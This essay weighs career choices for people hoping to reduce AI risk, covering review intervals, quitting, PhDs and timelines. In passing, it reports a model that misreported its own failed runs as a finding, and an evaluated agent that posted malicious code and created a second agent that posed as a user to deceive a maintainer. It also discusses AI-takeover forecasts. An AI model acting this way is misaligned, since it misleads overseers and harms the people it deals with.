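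If someone suggests a new job during a commitment, Lawsen can tell them when he will next review his options and that they would have to work hard to persuade him to consider it sooner. Some people feel so guilty about the options they aren't considering that they may do better with a firm promise.

As a rough cap, Lawsen also thinks the time spent purely on gathering information should very rarely be even 20% as long as the time spent on the work itself, and should probably be much less. For a two-year job, 20% is nearly five months. Rodriguez once took about a month to decide on a twelve-month role, or about 8% of its length, which he thought was reasonable. He contrasted this with someone who spends six months wondering whether there are any roles to apply for and then applies for three.

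### Evidence on quitting

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports an experiment on whether people leave too readily or too reluctantly. People struggling with a decision went to a website and tossed a virtual coin. There were 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job. Levitt, an economist, surveyed the participants two and six months later. Because the coin was random, he could compare people whose toss favoured a change with otherwise similar people whose toss didn't.

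On important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, a coin toss in favour of change made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Levitt estimated that six months later, the people who had changed because of the coin were 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. At two months the estimate was 0.6 with a standard error of 0.5, so there may have been no effect by then.

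The six-month estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points, which is hard to believe. It is so large because a toss in favour of quitting raised the share who quit by only 7 percentage points. People who got that result were on average about 0.36 points happier than those who didn't. The estimate divides 0.36 by 0.07, on the assumption that the whole difference came from the 7% who quit because of the coin. This division magnifies any error in the 0.36 by the same factor, and the estimate's standard error is 2.3 points. The result is some evidence that quitting helped these people, but not that it made them five points happier.

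The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics*. All of them were stuck on a decision and willing to toss a coin over it. Levitt measured how happy they were, not how useful their work was, and someone could easily be happier after leaving a job where they did a lot of good. The results also have little bearing on people like Rodriguez, who had no difficulty leaving. They are most relevant to someone who reaches a planned review, has already thought about leaving for months and still can't decide, and they give that person a modest reason to leave.

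### Evidence on exploring and changing field

A study of "hot streaks", periods in which someone produces much of their best-received work, supports trying several things and then concentrating on one. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues studied the careers of 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They measured success by auction prices, film ratings and citations, and used software to sort each person's works into styles or topics.

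People tended to work on an unusually wide range of things before a hot streak and an unusually narrow range during it. When people explored and then focused, the chance that a hot streak began at that point was about 21% above the baseline for artists, 14% for directors and 19% for scientists. These are relative increases, so a baseline of 10% would rise to roughly 11 or 12%. The chance was below the baseline when people explored without focusing afterwards, or focused without exploring first. The chemist John Fenn worked on many topics before concentrating on electrospray ionisation, which won him a Nobel Prize.

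Liu and colleagues describe the effect as modest and the evidence as correlational. Success could easily cause focus, since a scientist who happens to find something important has good reason to keep working on it. The sample also includes only people with long careers and a lot of output, so it leaves out anyone who explored for five years and then left the field. Fenn changed topics while remaining a chemist, which is very different from changing employers and types of work every nine months.

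Changing discipline is linked to worse outcomes even at the start of a career. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 PhD applications to one large public university. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average change of field was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, compared with a typical rate of 15%. Among those who enrolled, people who had changed field were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time, and they didn't publish more papers or receive more citations per paper. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that researchers' work has less impact when they move into new areas, across fields and career stages.

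A biologist who wants to do a PhD on AI safety shouldn't be put off by 0.8 percentage points. The slower graduation matters more for someone with short timelines. Neither team measured whether the new topic was more important than the old one, although greater importance is usually the reason for moving to AI safety. Xiang and colleagues also found some evidence that a reference from someone who publishes in the new field removes about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, although the result on their main measure could have been due to chance. A summer project with someone like that would be a good test of fit and might also lead to a reference.

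### Should people in AI review their plans every few months?

Someone who committed to a job for two years in December 2024 would first review that choice in December 2026. In the meantime, 80,000 Hours refocused on AGI and stopped listing senior jobs in several other fields. Two years may be too long to wait when AI is changing so fast.

The closest historical evidence comes from machine learning's last upheaval, the rise of deep learning, which took off after the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared in 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) tracked more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through this change and measured their persistence, meaning how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones. After 2012, more persistent researchers published more papers, but the papers had less impact. An increase of one standard deviation in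 persistence went with a fall of about 2.7 percentile points in citation rank.

The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew over the following years. A researcher who reviewed their direction every year or two would have had time to respond. AI is moving faster in 2026, so a penalty may well appear sooner now. Bao and colleagues studied changes of topic, which researchers can often make without changing employer. So it makes sense to review a project every few months and the job less often.

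A simple model suggests how often to review the job. If a review takes *c* years of work, reasons to leave appear *r* times a year, and each year of delay in acting on a reason loses *g* years of work, the best interval between reviews is √(2*c* / (*r* × *g*)) years. This interval minimizes the total work lost to reviews and delays, given that the average delay is half the interval.

Suppose a full review takes a month, a good reason to leave appears once every four years, and each year of delay in noticing it wastes half a year of work. The best interval between reviews is then about 14 months. If faster progress in AI makes such reasons four times as common, the interval only halves, to about seven months. A full review every three months makes sense only if a good reason to leave appears about five times a year. On these numbers, the objection is right that two years is too long for many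 people in AI, but "every few months" is too often.

A quick check takes much less time than a full review, so people can do it more often. When someone takes a job, they can write down a few events that would justify an early review: the employer drops the project, an AI system takes over most of the work, they halve their estimate of the years left, or they receive a firm offer that looks at least twice as valuable. Every three months they can spend ten minutes reading the list, and go back to work if none of the events has happened.

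## Trying to have the most impact this year

Many people who want to reduce AI risk say they want to do the most good, but then look for the job that would do the most good in the next few months, which is a different aim. A summer spent learning to run experiments may help nobody that year and still add more to a career than a summer spent answering emails at a safety nonprofit.

Lawsen explained the difference to 80,000 Hours with a comparison. Suppose he had won a million pounds but could give away only £1,000 a year for a thousand years. He should ask how to do the most good with the whole million, even if the first £1,000 then does less. He might, for example, hire researchers to work out where the rest should go. If he spent the first ten payments on advice that made the other 990 5% more useful, he would do as much good as about 1,040 ordinary payments.

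The comparison shows that total impact matters, but not that later years matter more. A year of training is only 2.5% of a forty-year career, but it is 10% of the years that matter if only ten years of someone's work will affect how AI turns out. People who expect AI to arrive very soon therefore have a separate argument for acting now, but many people hurry for reasons unrelated to timelines.

### Values and friends

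Rodriguez described some of these reasons from her own early career. She wanted to feel that she was doing good and living by her values, which to her meant doing the most important thing, not just a good one. She also wanted her friends to see this. Many of them were in the effective altruism community, and she was very aware of which jobs its members admired. She was drawn to employers whose value to the world was obvious to that community, even when she might have learned more elsewhere.

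Lawsen replied that her values were about doing the most good and didn't require her to do it this year. Someone who will help more people over their career by training first is living by their values while they train.

He also questioned which choice was the brave one, since among people who admire badly paid internships at tiny nonprofits, someone who takes a prestigious internship at a big company has to explain themselves. Lawsen suggested that people tell their friends they won't judge them for taking ordinary jobs to build skills. Rodriguez thought it would have helped her to explain her reasoning to a few people she cared about and ask whether they found it plausible.

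Asking friends whether a plan is plausible is probably more useful than calling an ordinary job brave, because friends can point out a flaw in the plan. Calling the job brave could just as easily flatter someone who mainly wants the salary.

### Suspicious convergence

Lawsen gave the example of a job at a quantitative trading firm, which offers fun maths puzzles, a lot of money and the admiration of people who have never heard of effective altruism. Someone who wants to help others may notice these attractions and start to distrust every argument for taking the job.

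This worry is known as "suspicious convergence", a phrase Lawsen took from a blog post. Convergence means the same option comes out best by two different standards. Suppose a person has ten possible jobs, and how much they would enjoy each one is unrelated to how much good it would do. The most enjoyable job then has a one in ten chance of also being the most useful. Someone who concludes that the same job is best on both counts should check whether they started from the salary and worked backwards.

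But on the same assumptions, each of the other nine jobs also has a one-in-ten chance of being the most useful. If someone would enjoy a job, there is reason to distrust their argument for it, but not to think the job is less useful. In reality, the enjoyable job probably has a better chance than the others, because people tend to work harder and learn faster at things they like.

Rodriguez summed up the mistake as ruling out a career because you have a selfish reason to want it, and ignoring the unselfish reasons for it. Lawsen would tell someone who gives prestige a weight of zero because most people care about it too much, "I was with you until you said zero." Having a well-known employer on a CV can help someone get a government job later, whatever their motive for working for that employer.

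He suspected that some people reject convention so completely because they still want status, but from friends who also reject it.

Lawsen's own first job was a good choice made for a bad reason. He trained as a teacher through Teach First, a British programme that puts new graduates into difficult schools after a few weeks of preparation. He chose it mainly to show one of his parents that teaching wasn't the easy option. He now thinks the programme offered much better career capital than the usual route into teaching, partly because top consultancies recruit from it, though he doubts he ever used that advantage.

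Lawsen recommends that people who tend to reject anything convenient ask a friend or adviser to go through their options with them. The friend or adviser identifies options the person wants to rule out for personal reasons and says which are worth reconsidering for other reasons.

### The student who runs a group they dislike

Lawsen has seen one version of the mistake many times. A student is doing extremely well in computer science, loves it, and may already have published a paper or two. The student also runs the university's effective altruism group, which is "a bit of a nightmare to organise" and leaves little energy for research. A summer project led to a paper, but on robotics, because the professor cared about that. The student thinks the robotics work is irrelevant to safety and that running the group is something useful they can do now.

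Lawsen would tell this student to find someone else to run the group if possible, and to get really good at AI. He thinks an introductory course for the five people who signed up probably matters far less than a slightly better chance of an important breakthrough later.

The choice may be closer than that, as a rough calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose any member who goes on to work on AI risk would do as much good as the student. If the group raises each of the five members' chances of doing so by two percentage points, it adds a tenth of a career. The student could add the same amount by becoming 10% better at research. Leaving a group that takes twelve hours a week would free 360 hours over a thirty-week academic year, or about nine working weeks. Over a whole degree, a 10% improvement seems achievable, so the two options come out about equal.

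If an organiser who loves the work attracts twenty members and raises each one's chances by five percentage points, that adds a whole career, ten times as much as the reluctant student adds. So handing over the group would be much better than keeping or closing it. Lawsen said that some student groups have had a massive impact, and he guessed that this came mostly from keen organisers, not from people who felt obliged to do something they disliked.

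Other people turn to community work because they don't think they could work on AI themselves and hope to persuade others to do it. This makes sense for someone who is good at persuading and organising people, but a person who is bad at technical research won't necessarily be good at recruiting.

Community work is the right choice for some people. Lawsen imagined a project manager who can keep track of 500 things and wonders whether to spend six months thinking about the core of the AI safety problem. He would tell that person to "just do the organising". The work also makes sense for someone who will use the same skills later, such as a student who wants to run an organisation, and for anyone who finds it fun and has the time. Lawsen would worry about someone who does it only because they feel they must have some impact now, and doesn't expect to do anything similar later.

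### Which kinds of career capital pay off

People can waste years on "career capital" if they never decide what it should consist of. One anonymous contributor to 80,000 Hours complained that people are vague about it, and advised them to name the skills they want and check that a job would teach those skills. Another advised young people to spend a few years outside the effective altruism community becoming excellent writers, speakers or managers, because employers in the community would then compete to hire them.

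Of all the conventional wisdom about careers, Lawsen most wanted people to take seriously the value of a good mentor. He said he had probably learned more from Michelle, his manager at 80,000 Hours, than from anyone else in his professional life. He felt safe enough to tell her when he had messed something up and ask what he should have done. Without someone like that, a person can only try something different next time and guess whether it was better.

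Good mentors are scarce, especially in a small field of mostly young people. An ideal mentor would be good at teaching, have plenty of time, suit the person they teach and share their concern about AI. If one potential mentor in five meets each condition, and the conditions are unrelated, only one in 625 meets all four. Someone who drops the last condition has five times as many mentors to choose from, which is a good reason to look outside AI safety.

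Lawsen's example was a graduate student interested in clean air as a defence against pandemics. One possible supervisor shares that interest, but the student knows little else about them. Another produces outstanding students year after year. Lawsen advised talking to current students of both, and thought that choosing the better teacher is right more often than people realise. But contacts in the new field also matter. In Xiang and colleagues' study of PhD applications, a reference from someone who had published in the new field seemed to remove most of the penalty for changing discipline. A student with a mentor outside the field should try to find at least one collaborator inside it.

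Well-run employers can also teach people a lot. Lawsen noticed that many of the people whose quantitative thinking most impressed him had worked at Jane Street, a trading firm. He admitted that this is partly because the firm hires very talented people. A candidate can get better evidence by asking people who joined two or three years ago what they can do now that they couldn't before.

Lawsen recommended established programmes that turn inexperienced graduates into valuable employees, though he acknowledged that a tiny startup may give someone responsibility sooner. In 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (June 2025), however, Todd favoured smaller or growing organisations and warned against routine white-collar jobs, because AI might replace many junior workers while the number of managers grew. A graduate programme is still attractive if it offers good managers and difficult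 work, but less so if the first two years consist of routine analysis.

Early in a career, good grades help with applications, and professors notice students who come top in several classes and may offer them research work. Lawsen, a former teacher, admitted he might be biased in favour of doing well at school. Grades probably matter much less once someone has a record of real work, so a student who already has strong grades may gain more from another research project than from a few more marks.

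Savings let people take risks. Someone who saves 20% of their take-home pay and lives on the rest puts aside three months of living costs each year. After two years, they could take an unpaid trial, or leave a bad job without having to accept the first offer. Savings would also make people less dependent on government support if AI eventually pushed wages down, according to Todd's article for 80,000 Hours.

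### Two checks on a plan

Lawsen brought a habit from teaching into career advice. Before starting something, a person completes the sentence "I'll know I'm doing this well because…" with something they can measure. The computer science student might finish it with "by June I'll have designed an experiment myself, and my professor will have found nothing seriously wrong with it". Having a famous company on their CV isn't enough unless the student can say which later job it would help them get.

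His other check is to ask what you would want to choose if a luck potion guaranteed that any choice would turn out to be great for the world. Lawsen thinks everyone planning a career should know their answer, and shouldn't rule it out as soon as they start thinking about other people again. Their final choice will probably be different, but it needn't be the exact opposite.

The potion question helps people who suppress what they want. It is less useful for someone who already knows they want to be a trader and is looking for permission. That person would learn more from finishing the sentence about doing well.

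### When preparation goes on too long

Career capital is only useful if people eventually use it. Each promotion makes the next one look like good preparation, so someone who meant to stay in finance for two years may still be there after fifteen.

Another year of training is worthwhile only if it makes someone productive enough afterward to make up for the lost year. Suppose someone has 20 working years left and could spend the first on training that does no good in itself. They have 19 years to make up for it, so the training must make them at least 1/19, or about 5%, more productive. With only five years left, it must make them 25% more productive. The required gain rises as the years pass, while people usually learn less from each extra year of training. Someone who can no longer say how the next year would make them that much more productive should start using the skills they have.

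People's values can also change while they prepare. Suppose a person at a trading firm has a 5% chance each year of losing interest in AI risk, compared with 2% at a safety organisation. After five years, they would have about a 77% chance of still caring at the firm and 90% at the safety organisation. The years at the firm would have to make them about 17% more productive to make up for this, before counting the good they could have done in the meantime. These rates are invented, and the difference could run the other way. The student who spends three years running a group they hate might lose interest faster than a happy trader.

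A planned review date helps with both problems, particularly if the person tells someone who will ask about it. Regular contact with people who work on AI risk probably also helps, and it makes later jobs easier to find.

A stronger objection is that direct work is often the best training for direct work. A person can read about research for years and still not know how to find a problem that nobody has studied. Lawsen agreed, and said that if someone has an offer to be a research engineer on a safety team they think highly of, and believes research engineering is the most important thing for them to do, they should take it.

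Comparing training with a job that teaches nothing makes training look too good. Suppose someone with 20 years left in their career could spend the next year in a direct job that makes them 10% more productive afterwards, or on a course that makes them 15% more productive but does no good in the meantime. If they produce 1 unit a year now, the job leads to 1 + (19 × 1.10) = 21.9 units and the course to 19 × 1.15 = 21.85, so the job is slightly better. But if the job teaches nothing, it leads to only 20 units, and the course is clearly better. Kate's job was more like the second kind, since she soon found that she could advance no further at her nonprofit.

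### If AI learns the skill first

A newer objection is that AI may automate a skill before the person who learned it gets much use from it. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Todd whether the research and engineering jobs the organisation recommends are the ones AI will automate first.

Todd replied that when AI automates part of a job, the remaining part often becomes more valuable. Some engineers say that they are busier than before, because AI agents write more code than people can review. Similarly, cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an American bank branch from about 21 to 13, but this made branches so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. It fell only after customers moved to online banking. Todd therefore advises people to learn what is most valuable now and be ready to switch,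 since no skill is likely to stay safe for good.

According to Todd's article for 80,000 Hours, skills are most likely to gain value if:

- AI finds them hard, as with messy projects that take years to succeed or fail;
- organisations need them in order to use AI, as with directing and checking AI agents;
- the world could use far more of what they produce, such as research or healthcare;
- other people take a long time to learn them.

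This list is mainly about wages. Todd's examples include bespoke tea tastings in San Francisco, which would be hard to automate and might well become more popular, but wouldn't reduce AI risk. People who want to reduce AI risk should use the list to choose among skills that already help with the problem, such as information security, management or getting things done in government.

The first item on the list also goes out of date quickly. In 2025, Todd wrote that AI could handle software tasks lasting about one hour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in another category.

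Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, which resembles the work at many AI safety organisations. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for employees. They did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

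Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Research itself shows a similar gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result based on a single technique.

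These results suggest that research judgement is still worth learning in December 2026, but they are a poor basis for a plan that pays off only after six years. Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from its test because a model could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

The same arithmetic can include the risk of automation. Suppose a skill has a 20% chance each year of becoming worthless. Someone who spends a year learning it can then expect to use it for about four years, even if they have 20 years left to work. To be worth the year, the training must make them about 25% more productive, compared with 5% if there were no such risk. A one-month course in a skill with the same risk needs to make them only about 2% more productive.

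This favours short courses over long ones. Todd thinks one or two months of learning to code may have become more valuable, even if spending years on it has become less valuable. Todd also recommends deep expertise only to people who can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there, because the skill required will keep rising as AI improves.

Automation is a weaker reason to choose direct work instead. If AI takes over routine programming, it will replace the junior programmer at a safety nonprofit as well as the one at a bank. The nonprofit programmer will have done some good by then, but both will need something else to offer. Savings and colleagues who trust them will still be useful.

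The computer science student can therefore still learn a lot from a robotics project if the professor teaches them how to choose a question and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. If the project is mostly writing code to someone else's specification, the student should look for a different one.

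## The argument that one must work on AI at once

The computer science student who stays on the robotics project is betting that there will be time to use what the professor teaches. Other people facing the same choice think there won't be. They may feel no guilt and care little about what their friends admire, because they have an argument:

1. Transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will probably arrive within a few years.
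2. Work that people do after it arrives will be worth little.
3. I can do useful work before then.
4. Nothing I could do first, such as a degree or an ordinary job, would make me useful enough to justify the delay.
5. So I should start working on AI now.

Anyone who accepts the first four steps should accept the fifth. Lawsen agreed with much of this, telling 80,000 Hours that someone who knows AI is a few years away, and that all later work will be useless, shouldn't plan a 15-year career and spend most of the first ten years preparing for it. But the first two steps show only that a person has a few years, and someone with four years left might still do best to spend one of them learning. The conclusion that they must start now also requires the third and fourth steps, which are claims about the person more than about AI.

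### The case for urgency

In April 2025, Todd published *Should you quit your job – and work on risks from AI?* He thought that within five years, AI might be able to speed up science and automate skilled jobs. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* sets out the same case in steps. AI that powerful could compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten. In the process, it could help start a war between the US and China, hand power to a small group, or escape human control. The field working on these risks is still small. The chance that someone builds such AI is unusually high until about 2030 and falls after that, so the years before then matter most.

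80,000 Hours then, in effect, offers its readers a bet. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, a person who switched careers will have taken part in one of the most important transitions in history. If it doesn't, they can return to their old path knowing more about a technology that matters anyway. When 80,000 Hours announced its turn towards AGI, it added that there is still time to influence AGI before laws and norms are in place.

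Some people in AI policy also argue that their impact may be spread unevenly over a career. In most careers a person contributes about the same amount each year, perhaps a little more with seniority, so a few unproductive years at the start are acceptable. In a crisis, a few weeks can matter more than the decade before them, and nobody knows in advance which weeks. They compare the coming years to March 2020, when governments had to respond to COVID-19 very quickly. Some of the people who mattered most then had spent years on pandemic plans, but others were unprepared and mattered because they were well placed and reacted quickly. If AI policy is like this, a six-year PhD could take up the whole period in which a person might have helped.

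The same people think newcomers can catch up. Many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are narrow enough that one person can read nearly everything about them in a few months. They say they have seen many people go from knowing very little to being leading experts on one such question within about a year.

The starkest recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risks even within six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026)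 reports him as saying that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

One of his examples was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and told the maintainer the request was reasonable. Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano called the last three to six months "extremely alarming" and said they looked like what people might expect to see shortly before something really bad.

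Christiano has worked on the problem for years and led safety work at OpenAI and for the US government, so people should take his view seriously. But his odds are about AI, and a student who accepts them all still has to work out whether they personally could help in time.

### A median is not a deadline

People who feel the urgency most often quote a forecast as if it were a date. The forecasts themselves are probabilities, and they concern several different events:

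| Who made the forecast | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters Todd spoke to in February 2026 | AI can do AI research itself | End of 2026 | About 10% |
| Jack Clark, of Anthropic | AI companies automate AI research and development | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | November 2027 | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% |

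Todd reported the forecasters' and Clark's figures in his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Christiano gave his own figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026). He used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems much better than humans at almost everything.

Nobody in the table predicted a 60% chance of takeover by 2028, though it would be easy to combine "60% by 2028" and "takeover" in memory. Takeover might still follow soon after AI research is automated. Todd cited an estimate that once AI can do AI research, companies could plausibly make five years' worth of progress in one. So a person who expects automated research in 2028 can't count on ten uneventful years afterwards.

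Even the most alarming figures leave a lot of room. If Clark is right, there is a 40% chance that companies won't have automated AI research by the end of 2028. If Christiano is right, there are two chances in three that superintelligence won't exist a year from now, and more if developers do slow down. Todd divides the possibilities into three scenarios:

- People at the leading AI companies are right, they get an automated researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030.
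- They are somewhat too optimistic about bottlenecks, and the automated researcher arrives in the early 2030s.
- Adding more computing power soon becomes too expensive, and progress stays on a plateau for perhaps several decades.

Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that he had never heard anyone sensible name a definite year for AI's arrival. Once people spread their probability over many years, he said, the year in which they would do the most good can differ from the year in which AI is most likely to arrive. A 22-year-old might think AI is most likely to arrive in 2029 and still expect to be far more useful in 2033.

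None of this makes the first claim false. In 2023, Lawsen thought it reasonable to expect transformative AI in "the next few decades", and he replied that a few decades is the length of a career. That reply is less convincing now. According to Reed's summary of a recent interview, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. In December 2026, it is reasonable to believe that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years, but that belief doesn't justify planning as if later years had no chance of mattering.

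A one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is reason enough for a person who could help this year to act, even without a deadline. The difference between a median and a deadline matters mainly to people who would have to give up something valuable to start now.

### Decisions that come later

Suppose an AI company does automate its research in 2028. If AI systems then take control in Christiano's sense, someone who finishes training in 2029 will be too late, because nobody's work would make a difference any more. In most other outcomes, people would still have decisions to make, and some could be very important.

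Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for very rapid progress in AI. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "grand challenges" that could determine how well the future goes, including how to use AI to improve society's shared understanding instead of distorting it. Superintelligence that did what people wanted could solve some of these problems, but others would come before it existed. People also couldn't simply leave it to superintelligence to arrange agreements to share power after AGI.

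Decisions after the milestone weaken the claim that later work is worthless, but they also give some people a reason to start early. Forethought expects these challenges to come much faster than institutions can normally act, with little time for trial and error, and thinks people shouldn't expect to do well without preparing. For example, a treaty signed in 2031 may depend on a draft written in 2027.

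*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario for what the world should do, gives people a much longer future to plan for, because governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Development stops for a time in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top human experts, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Nations limit how fast their economies may grow, and the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens.

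The scenario is a recommendation, so it isn't evidence that a delay will happen. But it does show that the argument for starting at once is odd, because if the people now trying to slow AI down succeed, other people's preparation will have more years in which to be useful.

It also suggests that the value of later work depends on the kind of work. In a world where 8% of Americans have jobs, programming skill would probably be worth very little. Officials trusted by both sides in a negotiation might be more valuable than ever, since someone would have to agree to the limits on growth and check that countries kept to them. Programmers therefore have good reason to take seriously the claim that later work is worth little, while people heading for diplomacy or public administration have more reason to doubt it.

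### What a newcomer can do in three years

Rodriguez used to feel guilty that she wasn't working on AI governance, because she thought AGI might plausibly arrive within five to ten years. Someone then told her bluntly that she wouldn't be able to help if it came soon, and that the people who could help were mid-career and had already thought about the problem a great deal. She told Lawsen that this made a huge difference to her.

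Lawsen agreed that if a person needs five years to become useful, a high chance of AGI within five years shouldn't affect their choice, because they won't help in that case whatever they do. They should plan for the cases in which they could make a difference. Rodriguez added that a beginner who rushes in might even make things worse, since it may be easy to do harm.

The reasoning is sound, but it depends entirely on the five-year figure. 80,000 Hours' case for prioritising AI suggests a far shorter time. Because the field was small until recently, few people have deep expertise, and newcomers can often find a job after about 100 hours of reading and talking to people. Someone with a quantitative background can get to the technical forefront in under a year. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people can move into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months. If these estimates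 are roughly right, many people could do something useful within three years.

There are reasons to discount the examples of people who became policy experts in twelve months. These are the people whom others noticed, and we don't know how many tried. Four successes would be very encouraging if five people had tried, but not if two hundred had tried and the other 196 were still looking for work. Being the leading expert on a two-year-old question may also be easier than getting a minister to listen. And 80,000 Hours wants more people to enter the field, which gives it some reason to emphasise how easy the first step can be.

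A person can check the estimate in a hundred hours, which is two and a half working weeks, or ten weeks at ten hours a week. By the end, they should be able to name a piece of work they could finish within a year and someone who would use it. For example, a law student might plan to compare how three countries require AI companies to report incidents, and find an official who wants to read the comparison. If several people in the field can't think of anything useful the person could do within a year, the claim that they can help before AI arrives is probably false for them at present.

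The comparison with March 2020 supports starting in AI at once less than it seems to. Some of the people who mattered most then had prepared for years. The others had to be well placed already, usually in a job where decision-makers could see their work. A junior post with a parliamentary committee on energy could put someone closer to a sudden decision about AI than an isolated research project on AI would. However, the comparison is a strong argument against spending six years somewhere that is hard to leave and far from any decision.

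### The seven-year PhD

Lawsen told 80,000 Hours that if AI is ten years away, people should be willing to consider spending seven or eight of those years preparing and only the last two or three on the work itself. For example, he said it could be right to spend seven years getting a PhD, even if none of the research in it helped directly, for someone who would have the most impact in a research post at a major AI company, provided those companies really care about the qualification.

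Lawsen had three reasons. The obvious one is that people get better at things. The second is that he thought researchers would do most of the useful work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) very close to AGI, when they would know more about what it would look like. He admitted that this view was controversial.

His third reason was about neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance. People usually treat neglectedness as a reason to hurry, because an extra person adds most while a field is small. Lawsen thought this applied more to funders than to individuals. As a field grows, newcomers need direction, so someone who has developed good research judgement or learned to manage people can multiply their effect by guiding them.

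To take the logic to an extreme, he imagined that solving alignment required a seven-year project. Even if there were a 90% chance of AGI within seven years, he said, people should still start the project, because nothing else could work and they would already have lost if AGI came sooner. He didn't think any real project was quite like this. If there are other ways to help when AGI comes sooner, such as persuading developers to slow down, then people who spend seven years preparing miss chances to help, even when the preparation is excellent.

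The interview took place in 2023, and parts of this are now out of date. A seven-year PhD that starts in autumn 2027 ends in 2034. In the first two of Todd's three scenarios, AI companies automate AI research by the early 2030s, probably before the student finishes. Lawsen's example distribution from 2023 implies roughly a 35% chance of AGI within seven years, if the probability for years four to ten is spread evenly. Few people who accept Clark's or Christiano's figures would now put the chance that low.

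When AGI seemed ten years off, the claim that the best alignment work happens close to AGI was a reason to train first and work later. Someone who accepts that claim but now thinks AGI is two years away should conclude that it is already time to do that work. They may also not want to leave everything to the last moment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks that researchers can probably solve alignment, but not in three months.

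There are also more ways into the field than there used to be. 80,000 Hours says that a couple of years before it wrote its case for prioritising AI, there weren't many clearly defined projects, positions or training routes. When it wrote the case, it could list more than 30 organisations and over 300 open jobs. In 2023, a PhD was one of relatively few established routes to a research career in AI safety, so turning one down meant giving up more.

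The point that ability can grow faster than opportunities shrink still holds. Todd made it again in May 2026, when discussing a college student who might not have graduated by 2029. He said that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He thought younger people should usually plan for a slightly later scenario than the shortest one, while established people, who have less to gain from preparation, could concentrate on the short scenario. He didn't think most people should treat it as "three years or nothing".

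A gain of ten to a hundred times is enormous, but it takes ten years. Someone who expects to have about five should ask what they could gain in one or two. A person who has never had a manager or finished a project is still likely to gain a lot in that time, because people often learn fastest at the start. The claim that nothing would make them useful enough to justify the delay is probably false for most beginners if the delay is six months, but much more plausible if it is seven years.

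Lawsen expected that most of the best PhD programmes would let students work on relevant topics, and he thought many people should turn down PhDs for reasons unrelated to AI. A student can also leave early, so in 2026 a reasonable test is whether the first two years would be worth it by themselves. Two years of supervised work on whether AI systems conceal their reasoning might well pass, but two years of required courses before research starts in the third probably wouldn't.

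### What hurried choices look like

Lawsen said that people who believe they must work on AI now, but can't get the jobs they want, tend to choose something that doesn't seem very useful but has some chance of helping. He said this choice may seriously harm their ability to learn or find work later.

His first example was independent research straight after graduation. The graduate gets some funding and plans to teach themselves everything. They often work alone with little feedback or mentorship, which Rodriguez pointed out is bad for wellbeing, and they may finish with little that an employer can judge. Lawsen had been excited about independent research for several of the people he advised, but most of them were fairly senior, already knew how to do research in another field, and wanted time to switch.

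Other people turn down a top engineering internship, or a PhD place with an excellent supervisor, because the work wouldn't help with AI risk this year. Sometimes they do so to pursue independent research instead.

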